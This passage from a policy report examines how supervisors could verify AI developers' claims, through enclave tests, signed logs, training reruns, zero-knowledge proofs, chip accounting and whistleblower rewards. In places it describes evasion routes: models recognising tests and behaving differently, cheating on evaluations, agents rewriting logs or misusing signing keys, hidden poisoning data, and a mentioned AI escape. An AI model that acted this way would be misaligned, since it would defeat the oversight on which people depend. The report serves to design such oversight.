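Schnabl and colleagues tried the method on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Their enclaves couldn't use graphics chips (GPUs), which normally run such models, so the researchers compressed the model to fit and ran it on ordinary processors. They asked it 500 questions from each of three standard tests. The accuracy figures are for a test of general knowledge.

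| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model on an ordinary processor | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Full model on a GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and, going by these prices, about 48 times as much as a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give 21.7 for the GPU comparison, but that is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the GPU's. At the enclave's speed, a test that produced a million tokens would take more than six days. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves that can use GPUs to bring the extra cost down to about five times.

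The drop in accuracy would worry a supervisor more than the cost, which will fall. The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower than the full one, so an examiner who tested only the compressed model might underestimate how well the full model would perform for customers.

By November 2026, Google had run a similar test on one of its own closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave that included an Nvidia GPU. MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks, supplied questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers from a private collection that no model had processed. The nonprofit AVERI encrypted the questions and judged the model's answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own set of questions. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, put the computing overhead at less than 5 per cent, but they take that figure from Nvidia and don't report measuring it. In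 a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the British institute had used only GPT-2, an old open model, and five rows of data.

The Google trial is the best evidence so far that such tests are practical, but it had several weaknesses. Each side is supposed to inspect the other's code, or at least confirm that any hidden parts use only functions that can't send data out. Google's code for running the model was too complex for this, and AVERI accepted the risk. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild some of the basic software to check its hashes. Google supplied both the model and the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the enclave's reports. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. A supervisor could reduce that time by writing one set of standard terms for all developers.

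Enclaves hide the test from the developer but not from the model, which can still recognise it and behave differently. An auditor who receives only a score also can't look for cheating, and cheating greatly changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Google trial, AVERI's staff could read the model's answers, and a supervisor should insist on the same access.

### What a perfect record can't show

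A log can accurately record a bad decision. If an executive releases a model despite a failed test, investigators can later use the log to prove who approved the release and when, but the log doesn't prevent it. Examiners also can't tell from a signature whether a model is safe. Tan and colleagues accept that a correctly signed model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a rare input triggers. Signed records do much to narrow the information gap, but they don't help anyone understand code that is beyond both the examiners and the developer's staff.

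False information can also enter a record when it is first written. *Transparency Logs*, transparency.dev's guide for log designers, warns, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." If an engineer writes down a test result of 98 per cent instead of 91, the hash will protect the false figure as well as it would the true one. Running the test in an enclave prevents this particular lie. But when developers filter training data in an enclave, the enclave can prove only that the filter ran, not that it removed everything dangerous.

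Somebody therefore has to read the entries. The owner of a website can check the certificate logs for certificates they never requested. Hardly anyone outside an AI developer knows which tests it ran, so false entries could go unnoticed for much longer. Examiners also can't verify that a search of an ordinary log returned every matching entry, so to find every failed test of the monitor they would have to go through the whole log, probably with software and at the company's offices. If they found a lie, the signature would make it much easier to prove who was responsible.

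Work that never enters the log is harder to detect. Atlas would reveal a missing step in the history of a released model, but a developer could train another model for internal use without recording any of the work. Examiners would have to learn about that model another way, such as from the company's spending on computing or from an employee.

AI agents make it more important to commit to records quickly. An agent with access to the log could rewrite an hour's entries until the supervisor receives the root for that hour. After that, the supervisor could detect any change. If a developer sent its root only once a month, an agent would have up to a month to rewrite entries. An agent that could use the signing key could also add false entries at any time, so the developer should keep the key on separate hardware that its agents can't reach.

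### What was in use by late 2026

Public logs have recorded website certificates for more than a decade. Signing AI models is a newer practice, but anyone can use the tool for it. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the tool, says Nvidia is adopting the signing standard for its public catalogue of models.

Companies also sell enclaves for running AI models, mainly to protect customers' data. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's service publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions, and outsiders can verify this policy. Anthropic has published a technical approach to a similar service.

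Systems that keep complete records of a model's development, such as Atlas, were still prototypes, and so was the system that Schnabl and colleagues built. Google's test used a commercial model from 2025, but one small enough to fit on a single GPU. Frontier models need many chips working together, which Trask and colleagues list as their next step.

Training in enclaves is further off. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls even fine-tuning a large model entirely inside an enclave impractical, because memory is limited and training slows down. Atlas had low overhead, but its models were small and its enclaves didn't yet cover GPUs.

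A supervisor could therefore require signed logs and hourly roots now, because the tools exist and cost little. It could start using enclaves to test smaller models, as long as the developer doesn't also control the verification. For the training of a frontier model, signed records would show only what the developer says it did, so the supervisor would need other evidence that the training happened that way.

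## Proving facts about a training run

A developer might record in a signed log that it trained the model behind its AI-written monitor for 90 days on approved data. A supervisor may want proof that the declared data and code produced the model's weights, and that the run used no more than a stated amount of computing. It may also want proof that the developer didn't skip a safety step, such as training the model not to interfere with oversight, and didn't do further training in secret. Examiners can test these claims by repeating parts of the training, asking for a cryptographic proof, or accounting for the developer's chips.

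### Repeating part of the training

Training usually starts from random weights. Software feeds the model a batch of data, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the model's errors, and moves on to the next batch. From time to time it saves a checkpoint. Anyone who has a checkpoint, the code and the next batches can repeat the training from that point and see whether it leads to the next checkpoint.

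*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a procedure, partly so that a model's owners could prove they had trained it if someone else claimed it.

1. The developer records the starting weights, the settings, the order of the data and regular checkpoints.
2. The examiner picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. The examiner reruns the training between each pair.
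4. The examiner accepts the record if each rerun ends close enough to the saved checkpoint.

Rerunning every training run to check it would be far too expensive. A government would need as much computing power for these audits as all developers together use for training, according to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023).

Jia and colleagues set out to stop thieves who falsely claim a model as their own and want to do less work than training it would take. Supervisors also have to catch developers that used forbidden data, which is harder because these developers have already done the training and know the true record. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that such a developer might put more resources into producing a convincing false record than it put into the original training.

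### Why examiners have to allow a tolerance

Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. Large groups of chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so two training runs with the same data gradually diverge, even if the developer carries out both as claimed.

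Choi and colleagues therefore measure the error in a rerun as

(distance between the rerun's result and the saved checkpoint) / (average distance the two runs moved from the previous checkpoint).

Examiners accept the segment if this ratio is below a set tolerance. If they set the tolerance too low, honest developers will fail, but raising it makes cheating easier. Later critics showed that a developer could pass the original test with checkpoints that no real training had produced. Some forgeries relied on starting weights that only looked random, and others on data made up or reordered to steer the model towards a chosen result.

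Choi and colleagues took away much of this freedom. In their scheme, the developer calculates a seed from hashes of all its data and a random number it chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in the data changes the whole order, so it is very hard to invent a second data set that would lead to the same model.

The developer can still try several random seeds and keep the model it likes best. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, warn that a developer can bias a model through its choice of seed even if it carries out every later step correctly. They propose proving that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one, but this works only for simpler models. For neural networks, a supervisor could issue the seeds itself and count how many the developer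 requests.

Choi and colleagues also devised a test that takes little enough computing for examiners to run it on every segment. A model tends to do unusually well on data it has just seen, so a genuine checkpoint should show the most memorisation of the latest batches. Running the tests on 1 per cent of the data takes about 1.3 per cent of the computing used for training. In experiments with a small version of GPT-2, the tests exposed invented checkpoints and cases where the developer had left out data it claimed to have used.

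Examiners can detect secret additions to the training data by rerunning a segment of the training run, but only if they choose the right segment. In one experiment, a rerun detected added computer code equal to 5 per cent of a segment's data. Memory tests can't reveal secret additions, because examiners don't know what data to test for.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a training run has 100,000 segments, of which 1 per cent are false. Each randomly chosen segment has a 99 per cent chance of being true, so checking 300 of them will find at least one false segment with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent of the segments are false, the probability falls to 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent.

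| False segments | Chance that 300 checks catch one | Chance that 3,000 checks catch one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

Three hundred reruns would use 0.3 per cent as much computing as the training, and 3,000 would use 3 per cent. Shavit thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than 20 per cent, so even 3,000 reruns might be acceptable, but ten false segments would probably still go undetected.

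A developer that wants to hide something can put it in very few segments. Large additions move the weights unusually far, so examiners know where to look. Choi and colleagues accept that their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, and that it can't detect backdoors. This problem probably gets worse as models grow. Research cited in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that the number of samples needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant, so those samples make up a smaller share of the training data as runs get larger.

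Liu and Sharma's own system checks the run during training. It takes a small fingerprint of the weights at every update, adds it to a signed chain, and replays a random 1 per cent of the updates. Training a model with 2 billion parameters on two chips took at most 19 per cent longer. The system caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or swap enough data to poison a model. But these changes were spread evenly through the run, and a single false update would have a 99 per cent chance of escaping replay.

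The practical version of the system also assumes that a developer can't tamper with a scrambled program running on its own computers. That assumption may be good enough for the public leaderboard of research models that Liu and Sharma have set up. A supervisor shouldn't rely on it when overseeing a frontier developer, whose staff and models may be very good at reverse-engineering software.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, poses a more basic difficulty. Choi and colleagues' method can't fix the order of the data beforehand, because the data don't exist until the model makes those attempts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes this limit and also leaves open how to prove that a developer did *not* use particular data. Frontier developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train agents, so a supervisor who could check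 only ordinary training would miss much of what shapes an agent's behaviour.

Examiners who rerun training also need the developer's data, code and weights, and chips similar to the developer's. Shavit suggests doing this on a cluster of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would hand over only hashes of its files in advance, then load the files themselves onto the cluster during the check.

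### Proofs that reveal neither the data nor the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an examiner that it did a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. This works because checking a calculation can be much easier than repeating it.

Most of the work in training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer says that multiplying two tables, *A* and *B*, gives a third table, *C*, and each has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The examiner can instead choose a random list of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and check whether

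*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

This takes only 3 million multiplications. If even one entry in *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, provided the developer had to commit to *C* before learning *r*.

Zero-knowledge systems extend this idea to a whole training step and hide the tables from the examiner. The developer commits to its data and weights, much as it would with hashes, and rewrites the step as equations in whole numbers. It then answers random questions about the equations. If the calculation were false, at least one answer would almost certainly be inconsistent.

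The proof uses exact whole numbers, so it needs no tolerance for hardware noise. But AI chips normally use rounded decimals in training. Unless the developer trains in the proof's number format, the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the model.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a proof of training for VGG-11, an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. Each training step used 16 images and took 15 minutes to prove. Neither the size of the proof nor the time needed to check it grew with the number of steps.

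More recent systems handle much larger models but prove less about them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews VeriLoRA, which proves fine-tuning steps that change only a small add-on to a language model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves how well a finished model scores on data that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. It doesn't prove any training steps.

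| System | Parameters | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | 10 million | Full training, timed per step | 15 minutes | 1.63 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | 3–13 billion | One step of training a small add-on | 2–4 minutes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Liang and colleagues | 1.1–1.5 billion | A score on 512 tokens | 41–59 seconds | 18–21 MB | Under 0.5 seconds |

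Liang and colleagues calculated their times by adding up separate measurements of the main operations, made with artificial numbers, rather than by timing a complete proof of a real model. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes, but the developer has to do this only once for each model.

These systems are still far from proving the training of a frontier model. According to Xia and colleagues, proving a VeriLoRA step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for a 90-day frontier run, the same chips would need almost 250 years to prove the run. Proving one step for a model with 7 billion parameters also uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so a single large chip can do it only by handling one layer at a time.

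A supervisor could ask for proofs of a random sample of steps. Some earlier systems do this, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). In a run of a million steps, proving 300 would take as much computing as 300,000 ordinary steps, or 30 per cent of the run. The examiners would have a 95 per cent chance of catching a developer that had falsified 1 per cent of the steps, but reruns would give them the same chance with a tiny fraction of the computing. The proof is worth the extra computing only if the developer can't let anyone see its data or weights. Even then, the proof usually reveals the training method, which may also be a trade secret.

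Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) say that governments still rely on developers' own reports to enforce limits on training compute, because no technical method of verifying training exists. Researchers disagree about how soon this will change. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang take the optimistic view in their paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

Applying these proofs to fine-tuning is more realistic today, and many safety steps are a form of fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fails if the developer skips or reorders an update, changes the settings or uses data outside an approved set. A developer could use such a proof to show that it had completed the agreed safety training, but not that the training had worked.

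### Accounting for chips

Even a perfect proof of one training run can't rule out a second, unrecorded run or a secretly fine-tuned copy of the model. To rule those out, examiners have to account for the chips that could have done the work.

Shavit proposes that AI chips occasionally save a hash of the model weights in their memory, at random times. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, read these hashes and ask the developer for the training record behind each one. A register of every chip's owner, starting at the factory, would prevent a developer from keeping a secret stockpile.

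Inspectors can calculate how many chips to check with the same arithmetic as before. Shavit calculates that 314 chips running for a year are enough for a training run of about 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 314 of them this way. If chips save a hash every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those in use will have saved at least one within a month. Inspectors would then have to check about 770 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of finding one that took part.

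Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Shavit estimated that 60 inspections a year would be enough to catch a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, which is slightly above the threshold in Thomas's plan for a self-regulatory organization. Shavit also estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. That estimate assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100.

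However, his plan requires security features that many existing chips lack. A developer with unlimited physical access to a chip might also disable the logging, though inspectors could often see the damage. AI chips are also used for work other than training, so some would have to be exempt until examiners can reliably tell the two apart.

Without special chips, examiners can still estimate the most computing that a developer could have hidden:

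(number of chips × operations per second × seconds) − operations accounted for.

A developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If examiners can match 85 per cent of that capacity to known work, the rest could do up to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for a hidden run above Thomas's threshold. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, the rest could do only about 4.7 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. Whether the supervisor could rule out such a run would therefore depend on how efficiently it thinks the developer could use its chips. Either amount would be more than enough to fine-tune a secret copy of an existing model.

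Much of the known work will be running models for customers, and a developer might disguise training as this. But running a model requires much less communication between chips than training one. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes verifying that a data centre's work has a property called compartmentalization. It argues that running models naturally has this property and that frontier training can't have it. If that is right, examiners could rule out frontier training in a data centre without seeing the developer's secrets or stopping it from serving customers.

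Recent proposals combine several checks because any one of them might fail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance this way, after significant research progress.

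*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a design that depends less on the chips. Devices on the network capture evidence of what passes between the computers, and the developer commits to its records before examiners rerun a random sample on isolated machines. Zero-knowledge proofs remain a second option in case they improve enough.

These proposals are designed for use between rival countries, so they reveal as little as possible. But a domestic supervisor can have a legal right to enter a data centre, count the chips and read the electricity bills. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that physical inspection can often replace technical methods that aren't ready yet. Inspection is probably the best place for a domestic supervisor to start.

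### Which claims a supervisor could check now

| Claim | Best available check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| These data and this code produced these weights | Rerun random segments | Small additions can escape, and reinforcement learning lacks an equally good method |
| The run used no more than a stated amount of computing | Compare the training record with inspections of the data centres | The developer might have used chips that examiners don't know about |
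| The developer didn't skip a safety step | Rerun the whole step, or require a proof if the model is small | Later training could undo it |
| The developer did no further training in secret | Match the released model's hash to the last checkpoint, and account for chips | The developer could still have fine-tuned a secret copy |

The claim about a safety step is the easiest to verify, because the step may be short enough for examiners to rerun all of it. That would remove the sampling gap, though examiners would still need to allow for hardware noise. The claim about secret training is the hardest, because it covers everything the developer might have done on any chip it could use. The hash can show that a particular released model had no extra training after its last recorded checkpoint, but it cannot rule out secret training of other models.

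None of these methods can prove that a model is safe. A proof needs a precisely stated calculation, and nobody has reduced safety to one. Liang and colleagues' method comes closest, since an auditor could choose a set of dangerous requests and get a proof of how the model scored on them. But the developer sees the requests, so the auditor can't keep them secret for the next test, and the model might recognise them as a test. Liang and colleagues warn against treating such a proof as a broader guarantee of safety.

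Many judgements about safety also depend on people or experiments. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that zero-knowledge proofs can't cover every calculation that relies on such outside answers, even if much more time is allowed for making and checking the proof. The proofs can cover these calculations if whoever gives the answers signs each one. For example, a panel of biologists could sign its verdict on each of a model's replies, and the developer could then prove that the panel had judged 98 per cent of them harmless. The proof would be only as good as the biologists' judgement. Experts can't sign a reliable verdict on an AI-written monitor if none of them can tell whether its code is sound.

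## Paying insiders to report what examiners cannot see

A developer can train a second model without recording it in any log, but the engineers who train it will know it exists. A supervisor can protect them from retaliation if they report it, and can also pay them a whistleblower reward if their information leads to a successful enforcement action. American financial regulators have offered such rewards for more than a decade, but the AI laws of California and the European Union offer none.

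### Checking a claim instead of searching for one

Examiners who read a small random sample of a developer's records would almost certainly miss a single message about the monitor's failure. If an engineer tells them which channel and day to check, they may need to read only a few dozen messages.

A tip helps as much with training records. If ten of 100,000 segments are false, 300 random reruns have only a 3 per cent chance of catching any of them. Suppose an insider says that the developer added undeclared data in a particular week, which covers 1,000 segments and includes all ten false ones. Then 300 random reruns from that week alone would have about a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one.

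Examiners can use a tip even from an engineer with a grudge, because they can check whether the message the engineer identified exists. If the developer had already sent the supervisor hashes of its records, it can't edit the message undetected after learning of the tip. But the tip has to be specific. An engineer who reports only that the company is careless about safety doesn't narrow the examiners' search.

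Insiders can also explain what examiners find. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who helped staff understand complicated transactions, pointed them to witnesses and documents, and helped them prepare subpoenas. An engineer at an AI developer who gave examiners similar help would make up for some of the expertise they lack, as well as some of the information.

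### How the SEC pays for tips

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. The programme works in four steps.

1. Someone voluntarily gives the SEC original information, which has to come from that person's own knowledge or analysis. People who wait until the SEC asks them about the subject don't qualify.
2. The SEC investigates. If the information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can claim an award.
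3. The SEC sets the award at 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects. It pays more for important information and for help with the investigation. It pays less to people who delayed unreasonably or took part in the wrongdoing.
4. The money comes from a fund that the SEC fills with penalties from firms and people who broke securities law.

The SEC generally has to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, and people can stay anonymous if they report through a lawyer. The law also forbids employers to retaliate, and courts can award double back pay to someone fired for reporting. But since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, this protection has covered only people who reported to the SEC, so an employee who tells only a manager has to rely on other laws.

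In the year to September 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 tips, roughly 12,000 of them from just two people. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, an average of about $1.25 million each. The year before, it had awarded $255 million, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). The firm notes that the agency's staff shrank by 17 per cent during the year and that its enforcement priorities were changing. The award fund held about $319 million at the end of the year, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the drop. Advocates quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* warn that fewer people will come forward if the SEC keeps denying awards.

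Insiders haven't stopped reporting to the SEC yet. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* reports that the SEC received about 11,000 tips in both 2023 and 2024, excluding those from two prolific filers. The comparable figure for 2025 is about 15,000. But employees may take several years to notice that a programme has become less generous.

### The evidence on rewards

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. The SEC didn't yet have its reward programme, but the False Claims Act already paid people who reported fraud against the government, which is a large customer of health care companies. In health care, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per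 cent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, so the payments may not explain the whole gap.

Tips also seem to strengthen cases. Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde (2018) compared American enforcement actions for false financial reporting with and without a whistleblower. When a whistleblower was involved, firms paid roughly $90 million more on average, executives' prison sentences were more than two years longer, and regulators finished sooner. Whistleblowers may be more likely to come forward about the worst frauds, though, which would explain some of these differences.

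A supervisor would most like to know whether rewards prevent wrongdoing. Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies that first became exposed to paid whistleblowing under the Dodd-Frank Act with companies already exposed to it under similar state laws. They estimated that the Act reduced accounting fraud in the first group by 12 to 22 per cent. This result is the most encouraging but also depends the most on assumptions, because nobody can count undetected frauds.

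Whistleblowers filed more cases under the False Claims Act after court decisions raised the payments they could expect (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021). The government also spent longer investigating the cases, and a larger share ended in a settlement. Critics say that larger rewards attract worthless claims, but if the extra cases had been mostly worthless, the share that settled should have fallen.

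In July 2014, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority advised Parliament against rewards after looking at the American programmes. They found no evidence that payments increased the number or quality of reports. They also expected a costly bureaucracy that would pay only a few people, and worried about malicious reports and harm to firms' internal channels. Three of the four studies above came later, so the regulators' complaint about the evidence is now out of date, but their worry about internal channels is harder to dismiss.

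Britain has since changed course in some areas. In 2023 its competition authority raised the maximum reward for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. In November 2025 the tax authority began offering informants 15 to 30 per cent of the extra tax it collects in cases worth at least £1.5 million.

People rarely report for money alone. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, while 27 per cent had a financial one. Between 57 and 67 per cent faced retaliation. Because every case involved someone who did speak up, and only four of the people used a legal process that could have paid them, the sample can't show how many others would have come forward for a reward.

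All these studies concern conduct that was already illegal, mostly fraud, where investigators can often count the money. Rewards would probably work about as well for reporting a developer that falsified its training records. It is much less clear that they would work when an engineer wants to report a legal product as too dangerous to release.

### Protection without payment

Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* explains that some whistleblower laws only let employees sue an employer that retaliates, while others also pay them for reporting. Almost all the law on AI whistleblowers protects them without paying them.

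| Law | Reports it covers | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | Security flaws, violations of federal law, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | None |
| California's SB 53 | Violations of the Act, and dangers that could be catastrophic | None |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Breaches of the AI Act | None |
| US laws on federal contractors | Misconduct in government contracts, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | None |
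| False Claims Act | Fraud against the US government | Usually 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered |

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before a new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. They have also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

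The bill's main advantage is that employees wouldn't have to identify a law that was broken. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that person. Employees of federal contractors may be better off than most, because the law already protects them when they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety (*EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors*, National Law Review, 2026).

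SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects fewer warnings. The danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Act's special protection also covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, so an engineer who noticed a danger while working on an ordinary product might not be covered. The Act does require the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel and to give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report.

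From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the general Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. Under the directive, the body that receives a report has seven days to acknowledge it and normally three months to give feedback. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, present this timetable as a model and say that people stay silent mainly because they believe nothing will happen.

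Ganz and Koch also want any agency that receives reports to have technical experts available. Otherwise an engineer could explain to an official exactly why the monitor is unsafe, and the official might not recognise the report's importance.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

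Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. He wrote that the company told him in person, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied leaking any.

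OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, but didn't say what it was. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the recommendations in the open letter, where the researchers asked it to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor its models.

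Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that "mishandling" information can mean anything from a pretext to something no company could overlook. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may have made other employees more cautious. Balesni wrote in a post quoted by CNBC that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to the three researchers and to outside groups.

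Even if the researchers' account is correct, SB 53 might not help them much. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR. A legislature could easily add evaluators who work inside developers to that list. It could also adopt two rules that Ganz and Koch recommend. A dismissal within 90 days of a protected report would count as retaliation unless the company showed otherwise, and the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Under those rules, if the researchers' conversations had counted as protected reports, OpenAI would have had to show a court what the breach of trust was.

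### What an insider stands to lose

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he believed this could cost him nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. He couldn't have known then that OpenAI would back down after the press reported on its exit agreements. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, according to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024). It also released most former employees from such promises.

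OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that their agreements had made them give up any right to whistleblower awards, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has a stake in the subject. But companies could easily defeat a reward programme with such terms, so any new law should make them void.

California's penalties are too small to support rewards like the SEC's. SB 53 limits them to $1 million per violation, while the SEC's programme requires sanctions of more than $1 million, so a single violation could never qualify, though several in one case might. If California dropped the threshold and paid the full 30 per cent, the award for one violation would be at most $300,000. Ganz and Koch use self-reported data to put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, roughly half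 of it equity, so such an award would replace less than seven months' pay.

The chance of receiving an award matters as much as its size. Let *A* be the award, *s* the chance that a report earns it, *L* what the insider would lose through retaliation, and *r* the chance of that happening. Someone who cared only about money would report if

*s* × *A* > *r* × *L*.

Suppose an engineer who reports has a 60 per cent chance of losing $2 million through retaliation and a 25 per cent chance of receiving an award. The award would have to exceed $4.8 million for reporting to pay. If awards are 30 per cent of the sanction, the sanction would have to exceed $16 million. If confidentiality halved the chance of retaliation, an award of $2.4 million would be enough. Good confidentiality is therefore worth millions of dollars in rewards, and costs much less. Most insiders also care about more than money,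 so a smaller award may persuade someone who already wants to speak but has a mortgage to pay.

Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of the sanction than the SEC does, unless sanctions are so high that the SEC's share would make up for the careers they give up. The award should be smaller than the sanction, because otherwise a company and an employee could break a rule together, report it and split the profit. The EU doesn't pay whistleblowers, although its penalties are large enough for such a scheme. A developer with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million under the AI Act, and a tenth of that would be €60 million.

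The closest thing in Congress to a reward for reporting on AI is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a policy institute briefing, says the bill's sponsors modelled it on the SEC's programme. Under the House version, awards would be 10 to 30 per cent of a collected fine above $1 million, and foreigners could claim them, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its own version in May 2026, as Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* records. Export officers could use such reports. Lawfare recounts that a research firm discovered one violation by examining a Huawei chip, after the manufacturer TSMC had already shipped millions of chips to China.

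An insider at a chip supplier could also help examiners find computers that a developer had left out of its accounts. But the bill would pay nothing to an engineer who reported that a developer's monitor didn't work.

### When nobody has broken a law

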